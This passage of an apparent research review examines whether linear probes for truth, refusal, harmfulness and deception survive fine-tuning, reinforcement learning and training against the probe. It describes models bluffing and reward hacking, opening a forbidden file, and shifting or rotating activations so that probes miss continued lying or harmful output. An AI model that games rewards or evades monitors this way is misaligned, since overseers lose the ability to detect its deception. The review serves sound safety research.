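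The directions from the three versions were very similar. Du and colleagues applied the base model's probe to the instruct model, and it was 81% to 99% accurate, depending on the test set. Its accuracy was always within four percentage points of that of the instruct model's own probe, and was higher on three of the six sets. Adding the base model's direction to the instruct model's activations also shifted the model's true-or-false judgements about as effectively as adding its own direction. Results on Mistral 7B were similar.

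In the same study, post-training changed how the model represented refusal, although it largely kept the model's representation of truth. Removing the instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's refusal direction cut them only to 95%.

An older result also supports this, but is weaker evidence. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fitted truth probes on more than 40 datasets using Llama 2 7B, then applied the frozen probes to a fine-tuned version of the model. Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks rose from 69.2% to 75.2% for one type of probe and from 70.5% to 74.5% for another. But the fine-tuning had taught the model to judge whether answers were correct, using the same data as the probes, so it is not surprising that the probes became more accurate. Training on legal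 documents or code might not have the same effect.

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a question-answering dataset. The model became less honest, often inventing answers to unanswerable questions instead of admitting that it didn't know. Probes fitted on the original model still separated answerable from unanswerable questions when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model, whether the fine-tuning used LoRA or updated all the weights. The model also recovered much of its honest behaviour after 60 steps of training on suitable examples. The fine-tuning had apparently damaged the model's habit of admitting ignorance more than its ability to recognise when it didn't know.

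Fine-tuning can even make a distinction easier to read. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), the best newly trained probes had AUCs between 0.725 and 0.838 on five models before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning the models on wrong answers raised these AUCs by 0.16 to 0.28. However, the probes may have partly learned to recognise traces of the fine-tuning itself, which would not help find lies in a model not trained this way.

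If truth directions usually survive fine-tuning, researchers can use a frozen probe to measure whether the training has changed a model's beliefs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) takes this approach. On the unmodified models, its truth probes reached AUCs of 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B on data they had not been fitted to. If a statement's score changes after fine-tuning, the model's belief may have changed or the representation may have moved. Scoring uncontroversial facts with the same probe helps to tell these apart, because a moved representation would change those scores too.

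### Why some probes survive and others fail

Refusal was the most stable target in Duan's study but the one that changed in the study by Du and colleagues. These results seem to contradict each other, but Duan started with instruct models already trained to refuse, while Du and colleagues started with base models, before post-training had built most of that behaviour. A representation that is still forming is likely to move more than one that is already in place. Duan also tested only whether a probe could sort prompts, whereas Du and colleagues tested whether a direction could control what the model did.

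This may also explain why truth directions still work after fine-tuning. A model has to learn many facts to predict a huge body of text, and Du and colleagues conclude that its representation of which statements are true mostly develops during pretraining. Later training can use that representation as it is. But the role of AI assistant is itself a product of post-training, so a frozen probe for lies told in that role might fare more like the refusal direction than the truth direction. Neither study tested this.

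Du and colleagues report accuracy on short, unambiguous statements, and that measure would hide the kind of loss Duan found at a 1% false-positive rate. A truth probe whose accuracy stays within four points of its value before fine-tuning could still raise too many false alarms to be useful as a monitor.

A probe can still work after a large change in the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes keep working on models trained to imitate another model's outputs, even though the representation has rotated. A frozen probe depends only on the gap and the spread along its own direction, so large changes elsewhere in the space don't affect it. But even a modest change along that direction can ruin it.

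### After reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning poses a more serious version of the problem, because it can teach a model to give false answers when those earn more reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) deliberately produced this effect and then tested what a probe fitted before the training could still detect.

Their main task uses logic puzzles in which the model gets some facts and rules and has to say whether a conclusion follows. If it answers "underivable", it must list everything that does follow. It earns a reward r if a program finds the list correct, and nothing otherwise. If it answers "derivable", it gets a smaller reward b even without a valid proof. The researchers designed this flaw to imitate a common situation in programming, where tests can prove that code has a bug but can't prove that it has none.

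On a puzzle whose conclusion doesn't follow, answering "derivable" is a bluff that always earns a reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model, a version of Qwen2.5-3B, produced a correct list in 77% of its attempts. With r = 0.621 and b = 0.6, an honest attempt therefore earned an average reward of 0.48, while a bluff earned 0.6. In training runs with these rewards, the model still gave the honest verdict on 68 to 89% of underivable puzzles after 20 steps, but on at most 2% after 40 steps.

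Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to predict whether a puzzle's conclusion followed, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. It was 99% accurate. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, and its AUC was still between 0.92 and 0.99. So the models' activations still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle even though their answers no longer did.

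The old threshold, however, misclassified between 55% and 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable. In the run with the harshest rewards, the frozen probe had an AUC of 0.916 but an accuracy of only 50.8%, while a fresh probe was 97.5% accurate. In runs that stayed honest, underivable puzzles had average scores between −18 and −9, well below the threshold of zero. In the collapsed runs, their averages rose to between +2 and +13. Derivable puzzles still scored higher on average, at +22 to +27, but most puzzles of both kinds were now above the threshold.

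The probe makes the same errors as the model, so comparing the two would not reveal that the model is bluffing. Raising the probe's threshold would fix most of its errors, but an overseer would need some puzzles with known answers to discover that the threshold was too low.

The shift may come from an ambiguity in the probe's original training data, a problem that *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses in earlier work on fine-tuned models. When a model answers truthfully, the correct answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so labels from such cases can't determine which of the two a probe learns to detect. In the earlier work, when models answered falsely, probes at middle layers usually kept indicating the correct answer, while probes at later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

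Bottman and Oblomkov's results fit this account. They fitted their probe at layer 27 on a model that was usually right, and the bluffing moved its scores partway toward the false answer. At layer 25, the AUC in the collapsed runs was 0.99 or higher. If the account is right, part of the apparent drift is a flaw the probe had from the start, and a developer could reduce it by including cases in the probe's training data where the model knows the answer but gives a different one.

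The evidence is limited because it comes from a 3-billion-parameter model on an artificial task, and because the probe detects a fact about the puzzle rather than an intention to deceive. On a harder version of the puzzles, where the original probe was only 90% accurate, AUCs in six collapsed runs were between 0.895 and 0.953.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared probe directions in Qwen3-0.6B before and after reinforcement learning. The probes separated reasoning problems from questions of factual recall. Probes trained separately on the model before and after reinforcement learning both had an AUC of 1.00. Yet the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only 0.445 across the layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 64 degrees. The directions changed little in the earliest layers and most around the middle of the network.

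Nabi did not test a frozen probe, so the experiment does not show that one would have failed. When classes are far apart, many directions can separate them. Even within the original model, two standard ways of finding the direction gave directions with an average cosine of 0.85, and both separated the classes almost perfectly. The task was also easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.991. The experiment does show that a perfect score from a fresh probe is no evidence that the old direction still holds. This matters for any method that picks a direction before training and relies on it throughout.

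A fresh probe can also mislead in the opposite way. Bottman and Oblomkov cite an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Probes refitted on examples from the coding task still separated cheating from honest code, but refitted probes for general deception did much worse. Someone who tried only the general probes might have concluded that training had erased the signal. A fresh probe's failure is good evidence of erasure only when its training examples resemble the behaviour it is meant to detect.

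## Penalising the probe's reading directly in the loss

None of the training described so far had a probe in its objective, so any harm to the probe was accidental. A developer can also add the probe's score to the loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. A linear probe is a simple formula, so the training software can calculate how each of the model's weights affects the score and adjust the weights to lower it. Researchers call this passing gradients through the probe. The risk is that the score falls without any change in the model's behaviour.

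*Representation Tuning* (2024) describes an early attempt with Llama 2 13B Chat. The loss rewarded both producing the right words and making activations similar to an honesty vector. The tuned model got significantly better at telling common misconceptions from reality, while models tuned only on the words never differed significantly from the original. Because the loss also rewarded the right words, the model couldn't satisfy all of it by rearranging its activations alone.

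The September 2026 paper *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, uses a loss that does not reward honest words. The probes are the only source of information about which responses are good.

### The objective

The loss for a single probe is

L = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL

where z = w·h + b is the probe's score for a token, a positive score indicates dishonesty, and the average covers the tokens of responses that the model has just written. The first term is a hinge loss. A token with a score of +2 adds 3 to the sum and a token at −0.5 adds 0.5, but a token at −1 or below adds nothing, so training stops pushing it.

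The KL term compares the model with its original version on ordinary, harmless requests, so it protects the model's general abilities but does little to directly restrain what the model does when asked to lie.

At each step, the model writes responses to 16 prompts, half from the honest class and half from the dishonest one. The software reads the activations, calculates the loss and updates a LoRA adapter. For any token scoring above −1, the loss falls fastest if the activation h moves in the direction −w, so the update changes the earlier layers to move h that way.

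The words of the response are already fixed when the penalty is computed. The gradient from the probe therefore pushes the model towards different activations for the same words, without directly changing which words it produces. The model's behaviour changes only if the altered activations cause later layers to produce different words in future responses.

### A cheap way to bring the loss to zero

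Suppose w has length 1, every dishonest token scores +2 and every honest one scores −2. Training could shift all activations by 3 units against the probe's direction, replacing h with h − 3w. Since w·w = 1, the new score is

w·(h − 3w) + b = z − 3

| | Dishonest tokens | Honest tokens | Gap | Hinge loss per dishonest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | +2 | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| After the shift | −1 | −5 | 4 | 0 |

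The loss is now zero, and a probe with its threshold at zero no longer flags anything. Its AUC is still 1.

The model can go on lying, because later layers can cancel the shift. Suppose the next layer multiplies h by a matrix W and adds a constant vector c. If training also changes c to c + 3Ww, the layer computes

W(h − 3w) + c + 3Ww = Wh + c

which is what it computed before, so the model writes the same words. Real layers are more complicated, but an approximate version of this trick would be enough. A comment under the forum post *No, detached linear probes won't save us* describes a more general version. Multiplying all the weights that read from the residual stream by a matrix, and all those that write to it by the inverse, can rotate the internal directions arbitrarily without changing the model's output.

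Another post, *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, argues that gradient descent will probably favour this kind of solution. Its example is reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Reward hacking probably depends on computations across the network, while the probe reads a single direction, and moving one direction takes less training than rebuilding large circuits. The post ranks passing gradients through the probe last among four ways of using internal readings in training.

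A common shift brings the hinge loss to zero, but training could also do this by moving the dishonest tokens to −1 and leaving the honest ones at −2. That would cut the gap from 4 to 1 and, unlike a common shift, would require the network to treat the two kinds of token differently.

### Why a fresh probe still works after a shift

After the common shift, a new probe can restore all the original scores by keeping the same weights and replacing b with b + 3.

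*LEACE* (2023) proves a more general result about when linear probes must fail. For any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's average activation. If honest and dishonest text have the same average activation, the probe can't do better than giving every example the same score. The converse also holds, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, so some linear probe beats a constant score whenever the averages differ. (AUC measures ranking instead of loss, and it can differ from 0.5 even when the averages are equal.)

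Shifting both sets of activations by the same vector does not change the difference between their averages. To stop every newly trained linear probe from working, training would have to bring the two averages together in every direction, and the loss on a single frozen probe does not push it to do that.

### Frozen and continuously updated probes

The researchers compared frozen probes with two kinds of refitting. In some runs, they updated the probe continuously, fitting it further from its current weights after each update to the model (for 2,000 more steps with a single probe). In others, they discarded the probe after each update and fitted a new one from scratch. Every refit used the same labelled texts, with activations from the current model.

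They also compared single probes with sets of 16, which they call polytopes. A set flags a token if any of its 16 scores is positive, so an activation is acceptable only if it lies on the right side of all 16 boundaries. Some probes take the activations themselves as input, and others take a non-linear transformation of them.

The full comparison covers harmfulness, not honesty. It uses Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse harmful requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal behaviour removed. A judge model scored responses to 40 harmful prompts from 0 to 1 according to how much they would help someone do harm. The researchers had used a different set of prompts to choose which checkpoint of each run to test. They then fitted fresh linear probes on the trained models:

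| Probe used in training | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: fresh probe's AUC | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: fresh probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Single linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Single linear, continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Single linear, refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
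| 16 non-linear, continuously updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear, refitted from scratch | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

With frozen probes, the hinge loss fell to zero while the models went on giving harmful answers. Training produced the common shift, in which the average scores of harmful and harmless responses fell together until the harmful average crossed the threshold. On Llama, this shift was visible within the first five steps. Sets of 16 frozen probes were no harder to evade than single frozen probes.

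Updating the probe removes the benefit of a shift. In the small example, refitting returns the dishonest tokens to +2 and the loss to 3, so training has to start again. In the actual runs, the updated probe's direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees as it followed the model's changing activations, and harmful answers became much rarer.

A low loss against an updated probe could have three explanations. The model may have stopped writing harmful responses. Training may have made the labelled texts impossible to tell apart, leaving the refitted probe nothing to detect. Or the model's own harmful responses may produce harmless-looking activations even though the probe still sorts the labelled texts correctly. The fresh probes' AUCs are evidence that the labelled texts remained separable, and the judge, which read only the words, found much less harmful content.

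When the researchers trained Mistral with each method on the same 500 to 1,000 pairs of responses, training against updated probes balanced safety and general ability better than DPO did. With 5,000 pairs, the two methods were about equal. An attacker who optimises a prompt against an activation-based detector can sometimes get past it, so these results don't show that the models are secure.

### Honesty under pressure

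In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against updated probes at 16 layers. They trained the probes on examples in which someone instructs a model to lie, taken from *Liars' Bench*, a collection of tests for lie detectors. They then tested the model on 100 prompts from MASK, counting an answer as honest if it didn't contradict what the model said without pressure.

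The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe per layer, 0.70 with sets of 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with sets of 16 linear ones, with little or no loss of general ability. The gains varied a lot between types of prompt:

| Type of MASK prompt | Before training | Single linear probe | 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a text | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
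| Writing disinformation | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Known facts | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Facts provided in the prompt | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Statistics | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| All prompts | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The pressure to lie in MASK comes mostly from roles and assignments, while the training examples used direct instructions to lie, so the improvement carried over to a different kind of dishonesty. The size of the improvement is less certain, because with 100 prompts each overall score has a standard error of about five points. The researchers also picked the checkpoint with the highest MASK score among those that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability, then reported its score on the same prompts, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. This also makes it hard to rank the three kinds of detector.

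The paper reports no honesty run with a frozen probe, so the evidence that updating the probe makes the difference comes from the harmfulness runs. A frozen honesty probe might do better or worse.

### What the trained models wrote

The hinge loss penalises certain activations but doesn't specify what a good response looks like. In the harmfulness runs, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses at the chosen checkpoints trained with updated probes. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama said a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. In another case, it seemed to comply with a request for malicious code but wrote a program that did nothing useful.

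Many other responses, especially from Mistral, were broken text, such as a list that counted upward. A judge that checks only for harmful content gives gibberish a perfect score, so the fall from 0.73 to 0.01 overstates how well the model learned to handle such requests. Tests of general ability didn't reveal the problem because they use ordinary questions, where the KL term kept the model close to its original behaviour.

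The researchers saw no such breakdown in the honesty runs. The original Qwen said that *Tyrannosaurus rex* was real when asked plainly, but when asked for a forceful article proving that it never existed, the model invented suppressed documents and whistleblowers. After training, it responded to the article request by saying there was no credible evidence for the claim and describing the fossils. In another test, the model played a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology and was asked whether members had targeted critics. The original model answered "No" and the trained model answered "yes".

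The new behaviour may not last through further training. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, using a new adapter. The harmfulness of the model trained against updated sets of probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest that the new training may simply override the small change made by the first adapter, but they haven't tested this. They report no equivalent test for honesty. A developer using this method would have to recheck the model after every later stage of training.

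### Fresh probes on other text

New linear probes fitted on the trained Qwen models separated honest from dishonest responses with AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. The responses came from the same source as those the researchers used to fit the probes during training.

To see whether the signal also survived elsewhere, they tested fresh probes on 100 honest and 100 dishonest examples from each of several other sources:

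| Test examples | Before training | After training with a single linear probe | After training with 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to the prompts used in fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A game in which the model tries to convince someone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| MASK | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Readability barely changed on the first two. On MASK, the probes did badly even on the original model, which fits the trouble Natarajan and colleagues had with the same benchmark. So the near-perfect AUCs come from types of dishonesty that were already easy to read, while the main evidence of better behaviour comes from a benchmark where probes work much worse. An AUC of around 0.7 would not be much help to an overseer trying to catch the lies the trained model still tells under MASK's kind of pressure.

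### Does repeated refitting train readability away?

Several months before these results, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) for studying training methods that use model internals. Nanda was more worried about methods that regularly refit the probe, for example every 100 steps, than about those that keep it frozen. Nanda thought a new probe could probably still read a model trained against a frozen one, but that repeated refitting seemed likely to produce a model whose representations are hard to probe at all. Nanda also expected refitting to make the training more effective, which would tempt developers to use it.

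The small example shows why this is plausible. If the probe is frozen, the training pressure ends once the activations cross its boundary. If the probe is updated, it relies on another direction that separates honest from dishonest text, and training pushes the activations along that direction too. If the model keeps lying, the pressure ends only when no such direction is left.

One commenter under Nanda's post objected that this conclusion needed another argument. The commenter distinguished three possible outcomes:

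- the model improves without rearranging its representations
- the representations move, but a refitted probe can still read them
- the representations change so much that refitting no longer helps, for example because the information has become non-linear

Nanda was willing to risk an unreadable representation when first training against a probe, but not when training against a probe refitted after the representations had moved. The commenter saw no reason why a move that a linear probe could follow should make an unreadable representation more likely, since the model might just make the same kind of move again. Nanda replied that repeatedly refitting the probe and training against it would eventually stop probes from working, because it puts much more optimisation pressure on "the property of being probeable".

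The Zurich and Tübingen results support Nanda's expectation that refitting makes training more effective, but they don't show the loss of readability. The representations changed a lot, but refitted probes could still read them, as the commenter thought possible, and harmful behaviour declined. If refitting had reduced readability, fresh probes should have done worse on models trained against refitted probes than on models trained against frozen ones. For the same kind of detector, their AUCs differed by at most 0.01.

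These runs were short, though. The harmfulness training lasted 50 steps and the honesty training 30, and the researchers tested fresh probes on two honesty checkpoints, from steps 17 and 18. They refitted the training probe after every step, far more often than in Nanda's example, but each run was shorter than the 100 steps between Nanda's refits. The models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and training changed only a rank-64 LoRA adapter, which limits how much it can alter a model. A prediction about what happens "eventually" could still hold for a larger model with all its weights trained for thousands of steps.

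There are also a few small signs of damage. When the researchers refitted the probe from scratch after each step, harmfulness became harder to read at some later layers. The reported AUCs don't reflect this because they come from each model's best layer. But *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, which describes similar experiments, reports that fresh probes worked at every layer. After Mistral was trained against updated sets of non-linear probes, a fresh linear probe's AUC on responses to the fine-tuning prompts fell from 0.97 to 0.91. An overseer who could read only certain layers, or who needed a very low false-positive rate, might notice such losses well before the best layer's AUC fell.

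Older research on removing personal information from text classifiers suggests what happens when training targets readability itself. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks on tweets for simple tasks, such as predicting whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji. A second classifier was trained alongside each network, like a continuously updated probe, to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's internal representation. The objective rewarded the network when this classifier failed.

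After 50 passes through the data, the updated classifier guessed race with 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance. A newly trained classifier of the same design reached 56.0% on the same data, compared with 64.5% on a network trained without the adversary. Across four combinations of task and attribute, the adversarial training removed between about a sixth and three fifths of the new classifier's advantage over guessing. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once helped to some extent, but none removed all the information. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same pattern in age-prediction models, where a separate classifier still recovered much of the information that adversarial training seemed to have removed.

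Sustained pressure can make information harder to read, as Nanda fears, but erasing it completely is difficult even when that is the goal. The failure of an updated probe is also poor evidence of erasure. Elazar and Goldberg rewarded the network for making the classifier fail, so it could succeed only by hiding the information. In the honesty training, a language model can instead satisfy the hinge loss by writing honest responses, which leaves the difference between honest and dishonest text intact. How often this happens probably depends on how easily the model can find honest responses.

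The pressure on readability may also depend on whether gradients pass through the probe. Bottman and Oblomkov cite Fel and colleagues (2026), who found that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable when its score is used in training, as long as no gradient passes through it. Refitting the probe also seems to matter less in this kind of reinforcement learning. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodically retraining the probes had little effect on how often the models became honest.

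## Using a probe to grade outputs without training through it

A developer can use a probe's score in training without passing gradients through the probe. The score then works like a grade on a finished response, and training makes responses with good grades more likely. There are three main ways to do this:

- Reward: the probe reads the model's activations for a response, and reinforcement learning uses the score as part or all of the reward.
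- Preference label: the probe scores several responses to the same prompt, and DPO trains on the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one.
- Frozen copy: a saved copy of the model from before training reads the text that the current model has written, and the probe scores the copy's activations.

A frozen copy can supply either rewards or preference labels.

### The part of the gradient that reinforcement learning drops

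Suppose a model with weights θ writes response y with probability π(y) and earns reward r(y). If the reward comes from a probe on the model's own activations, both π and r depend on θ, because changing the weights can change the activations for the same words. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) · r(y)

where the sum covers every possible response. The product rule, together with the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, gives the direction in which θ should change to raise J fastest:

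∇J = average of [ r(y) ∇log π(y) ] + average of [ ∇r(y) ]

Both averages are over responses the model writes. The left-hand average, the output term, makes high-reward responses more probable. The right-hand average, the probe term, is the only one that passes through the probe. It changes the activations so that the same response gets a higher reward.

Standard policy-gradient training computes only the output term, because it treats each reward as a fixed number. This is correct when the reward comes from outside the model, such as from a program that checks a calculation. When the reward comes from a probe on the model being trained, this method leaves out the probe term. A direct penalty on responses the model has already written instead trains the model through the probe term.

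A small example shows the difference. Suppose a model lies with probability p. A constant c shifts all its activations against the probe's direction, and later layers cancel the shift, so c never affects the words. A lie scores 2 − c and an honest answer scores −2 − c. If the reward is the score with its sign reversed, then

J = p(c − 2) + (1 − p)(c + 2) = 2 − 4p + c

Training can raise J by lowering p, which makes the model more honest, or by raising c, which only changes the activations. Only the probe term raises c, so training without that term changes p but not c.

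The same is true of any change in the weights that leaves all the output probabilities unchanged. ∇log π is zero along such a change, so the output term can't favour it. A participant in a forum dispute over this method gave the example of the rotation of internal directions described earlier. The rotation could stop a probe from detecting anything, but the model would write the same text, so rewarding the text doesn't push the model towards the rotation.

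When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, r doesn't depend on θ, so the probe term is zero and the same text always gets the same grade. If the probe instead reads the current model, a response's grade can still change during training, because activations drift for other reasons.

### How well the original probe survives

Bottman and Oblomkov cite the earlier finding that an old probe stays largely reliable when no gradients pass through its score. That finding comes from experiments by Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. The researchers work at Goodfire, which develops ways of using interpretability tools in training, so they have an interest in the result.

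In one experiment, Fel and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and the target itself was in a file that the model was told not to open. The model could also succeed honestly, by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range. They trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Without a probe, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

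The researchers then subtracted a probe's score for forbidden actions from the reward. They tried three versions: reading the current model without gradients, reading it with gradients, and running the transcripts through a different, larger model. All three nearly eliminated the cheating, and by the end the models solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles honestly. Subtracting a score along a random direction had no such effect.

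The original probe lost the most accuracy when gradients passed through the score. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions, fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates in that version and to between 0.87 and 0.90 in the others. Fresh probes reached 0.97 or 0.98 at every checkpoint in every version. These figures are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

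Calling the probe "largely reliable" is generous, since its error rate rose from about 2% to between 10% and 13% (an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.90). An operator who needed few false alarms would want to refit it.

The other experiment used the harmfulness setting from the Zurich and Tübingen study, with the same two models. When gradients passed through the probe, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the researchers kept refitting the probe used in training. When they used the probe's score only as a reward, the original probe's AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

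Those runs also differed in other ways, so Fel and colleagues tested the gradient on its own. They took a training run that graded text with a frozen copy and added a direct penalty from a probe on the current model's activations. The original probe's AUC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. This is good evidence that the penalty itself lowers the probe's AUC, though each harmfulness result comes from a single seed.

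### Good grades for bad reasons

The output term reinforces any response that earns a high reward, whatever the reason. In the small example, suppose the model can also tell a carefully hedged lie that scores −3. This lie earns a reward of 3 and an honest answer earns 2, so training favours the lie. The model learns to deceive even though the activations for each response do not change.

People on AI safety forums disagree about how much this matters. One critic likened moving a probe from the loss to the reward to giving a broken loss term to a slower optimiser. Reinforcement learning is designed to optimise quantities that have no usable gradient, so with enough training it should still find lies that the probe misses. The critic argued that slower optimisation isn't safer, because the pressure against lying is also slower, which gives the model more time to explore. The critic suspected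 that published results looked good because the runs were short. Even if only one sampled response in 10,000 were an undetected lie, a run that samples 150,000 responses would produce about 15 of them, which training could reinforce.

Others replied that this is a different kind of failure. The model might learn to write different things, but the reward doesn't push it to disguise the activations behind what it writes. The critic objected that activations depend partly on the model's own earlier words. A model that reasons in writing might therefore learn to write text that puts it in a state the probe classifies as honest, and the derivation above doesn't rule that out.

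Another commenter pointed out that developers have long trained models against something much like a probe. A reward model trained on human preferences is usually a language model with a linear readout from its last layer, and its use has done no obvious harm to interpretability. The comparison fits the frozen-copy method best, because a reward model usually scores text using its own activations, not those of the model being trained.

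A Stanford student project found that using an accurate probe as a reward can make a model less accurate. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-0.5B had correctly solved arithmetic puzzles that a program can check. The probe's AUC was 0.98, and using it to pick one of 16 sampled solutions raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. When they trained models using the probe's output as the reward, accuracy fell by 25 points in a model already improved by reinforcement learning and by 22 points in one that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The models had learned to imitate stylistic features that the probe associated with correct solutions.

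Picking the best of 16 samples puts little pressure on a probe, while training pushes the model toward whatever raises the probe's score. Yeung and Ramaswamy avoided the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the checking program's result, so that a wrong solution could not earn a high reward. This fix isn't available for most lies, because nobody has a program that checks them. Their evidence also comes from one course project on one task, with a model far smaller than those in the other experiments and a probe for correctness, not deception. It shows that this failure can happen, but gives little indication of how likely it is in a larger model.

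Fel and colleagues saw a milder version of this in the harmfulness experiment. At the best checkpoints, training with rewards from a frozen copy lowered a harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the models refused 14 to 20% of safe requests. With longer training, they produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless.

### Preference labels from a toxicity probe

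DPO limits the search because the model learns from a fixed set of responses. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (October 2025) compared preference labels from probes with labels from an ordinary text classifier. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training, to respond to toxic online comments.

They fitted each probe on 500 of the model's responses, averaging the activations at layer 20 over all the tokens of a response. A text classifier called RoBERTa labelled these responses as toxic or non-toxic. The original model then wrote five responses to each of 10,000 new prompts. For each prompt, they paired the response the probe rated least toxic, as the chosen one, with the response it rated most toxic, as the rejected one. In the baseline, RoBERTa picked the pairs instead of a probe. A third version used the average of ten probes'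 predictions.

After training, Wehner and Fritz tested the probes that had picked the pairs, two probes held out of training, and two fresh probes. In a contrasting experiment, they fine-tuned the model to imitate toxic comments and penalized it directly by adding a frozen probe's toxicity score to the loss, with gradients passing through the probe.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUC of probes used in training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of fresh probes |
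|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, classifier labels | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, labels from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, labels from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic responses 22 to 23% of the time, so every DPO run made it less toxic. Surprisingly, toxicity was harder to read after training on the classifier's labels, which involved no probe, than after training on a probe's labels (last column).

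Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to tell a probe's chosen responses from its rejected ones encourages a model to keep the features that the probe reads. They did not test this explanation, and it isn't obviously right, since the model receives only text in both cases. Another possible explanation is that the probe picks pairs that differ more clearly along its own direction.

The penalty runs are less informative because the penalty barely changed the model's behaviour. Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity rates of 38% and 35% on 100 prompts, a difference of three responses. The penalty also reduced the AUC of the probes used in training by only 0.016 to 0.032, and fresh probes worked as well as they did without it.

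All of these results come from one seed, and Wehner and Fritz describe them as noisy. The 0.770 could be low partly because a less toxic model produces fewer toxic responses for fitting and testing a fresh probe. The safest conclusion is that probe labels did not make toxicity unreadable in this small model. The researchers also acknowledge that their study can't show whether training removed the toxic intent or only the toxic words.

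### When lie-detector labels lead to evasion

Toxicity is visible in the text, so there was little for the model to hide. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a harder case in which the labels favour any lie that the detector misses. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the model runs an entertainment app that has recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and in the deceptive answer the model says no.

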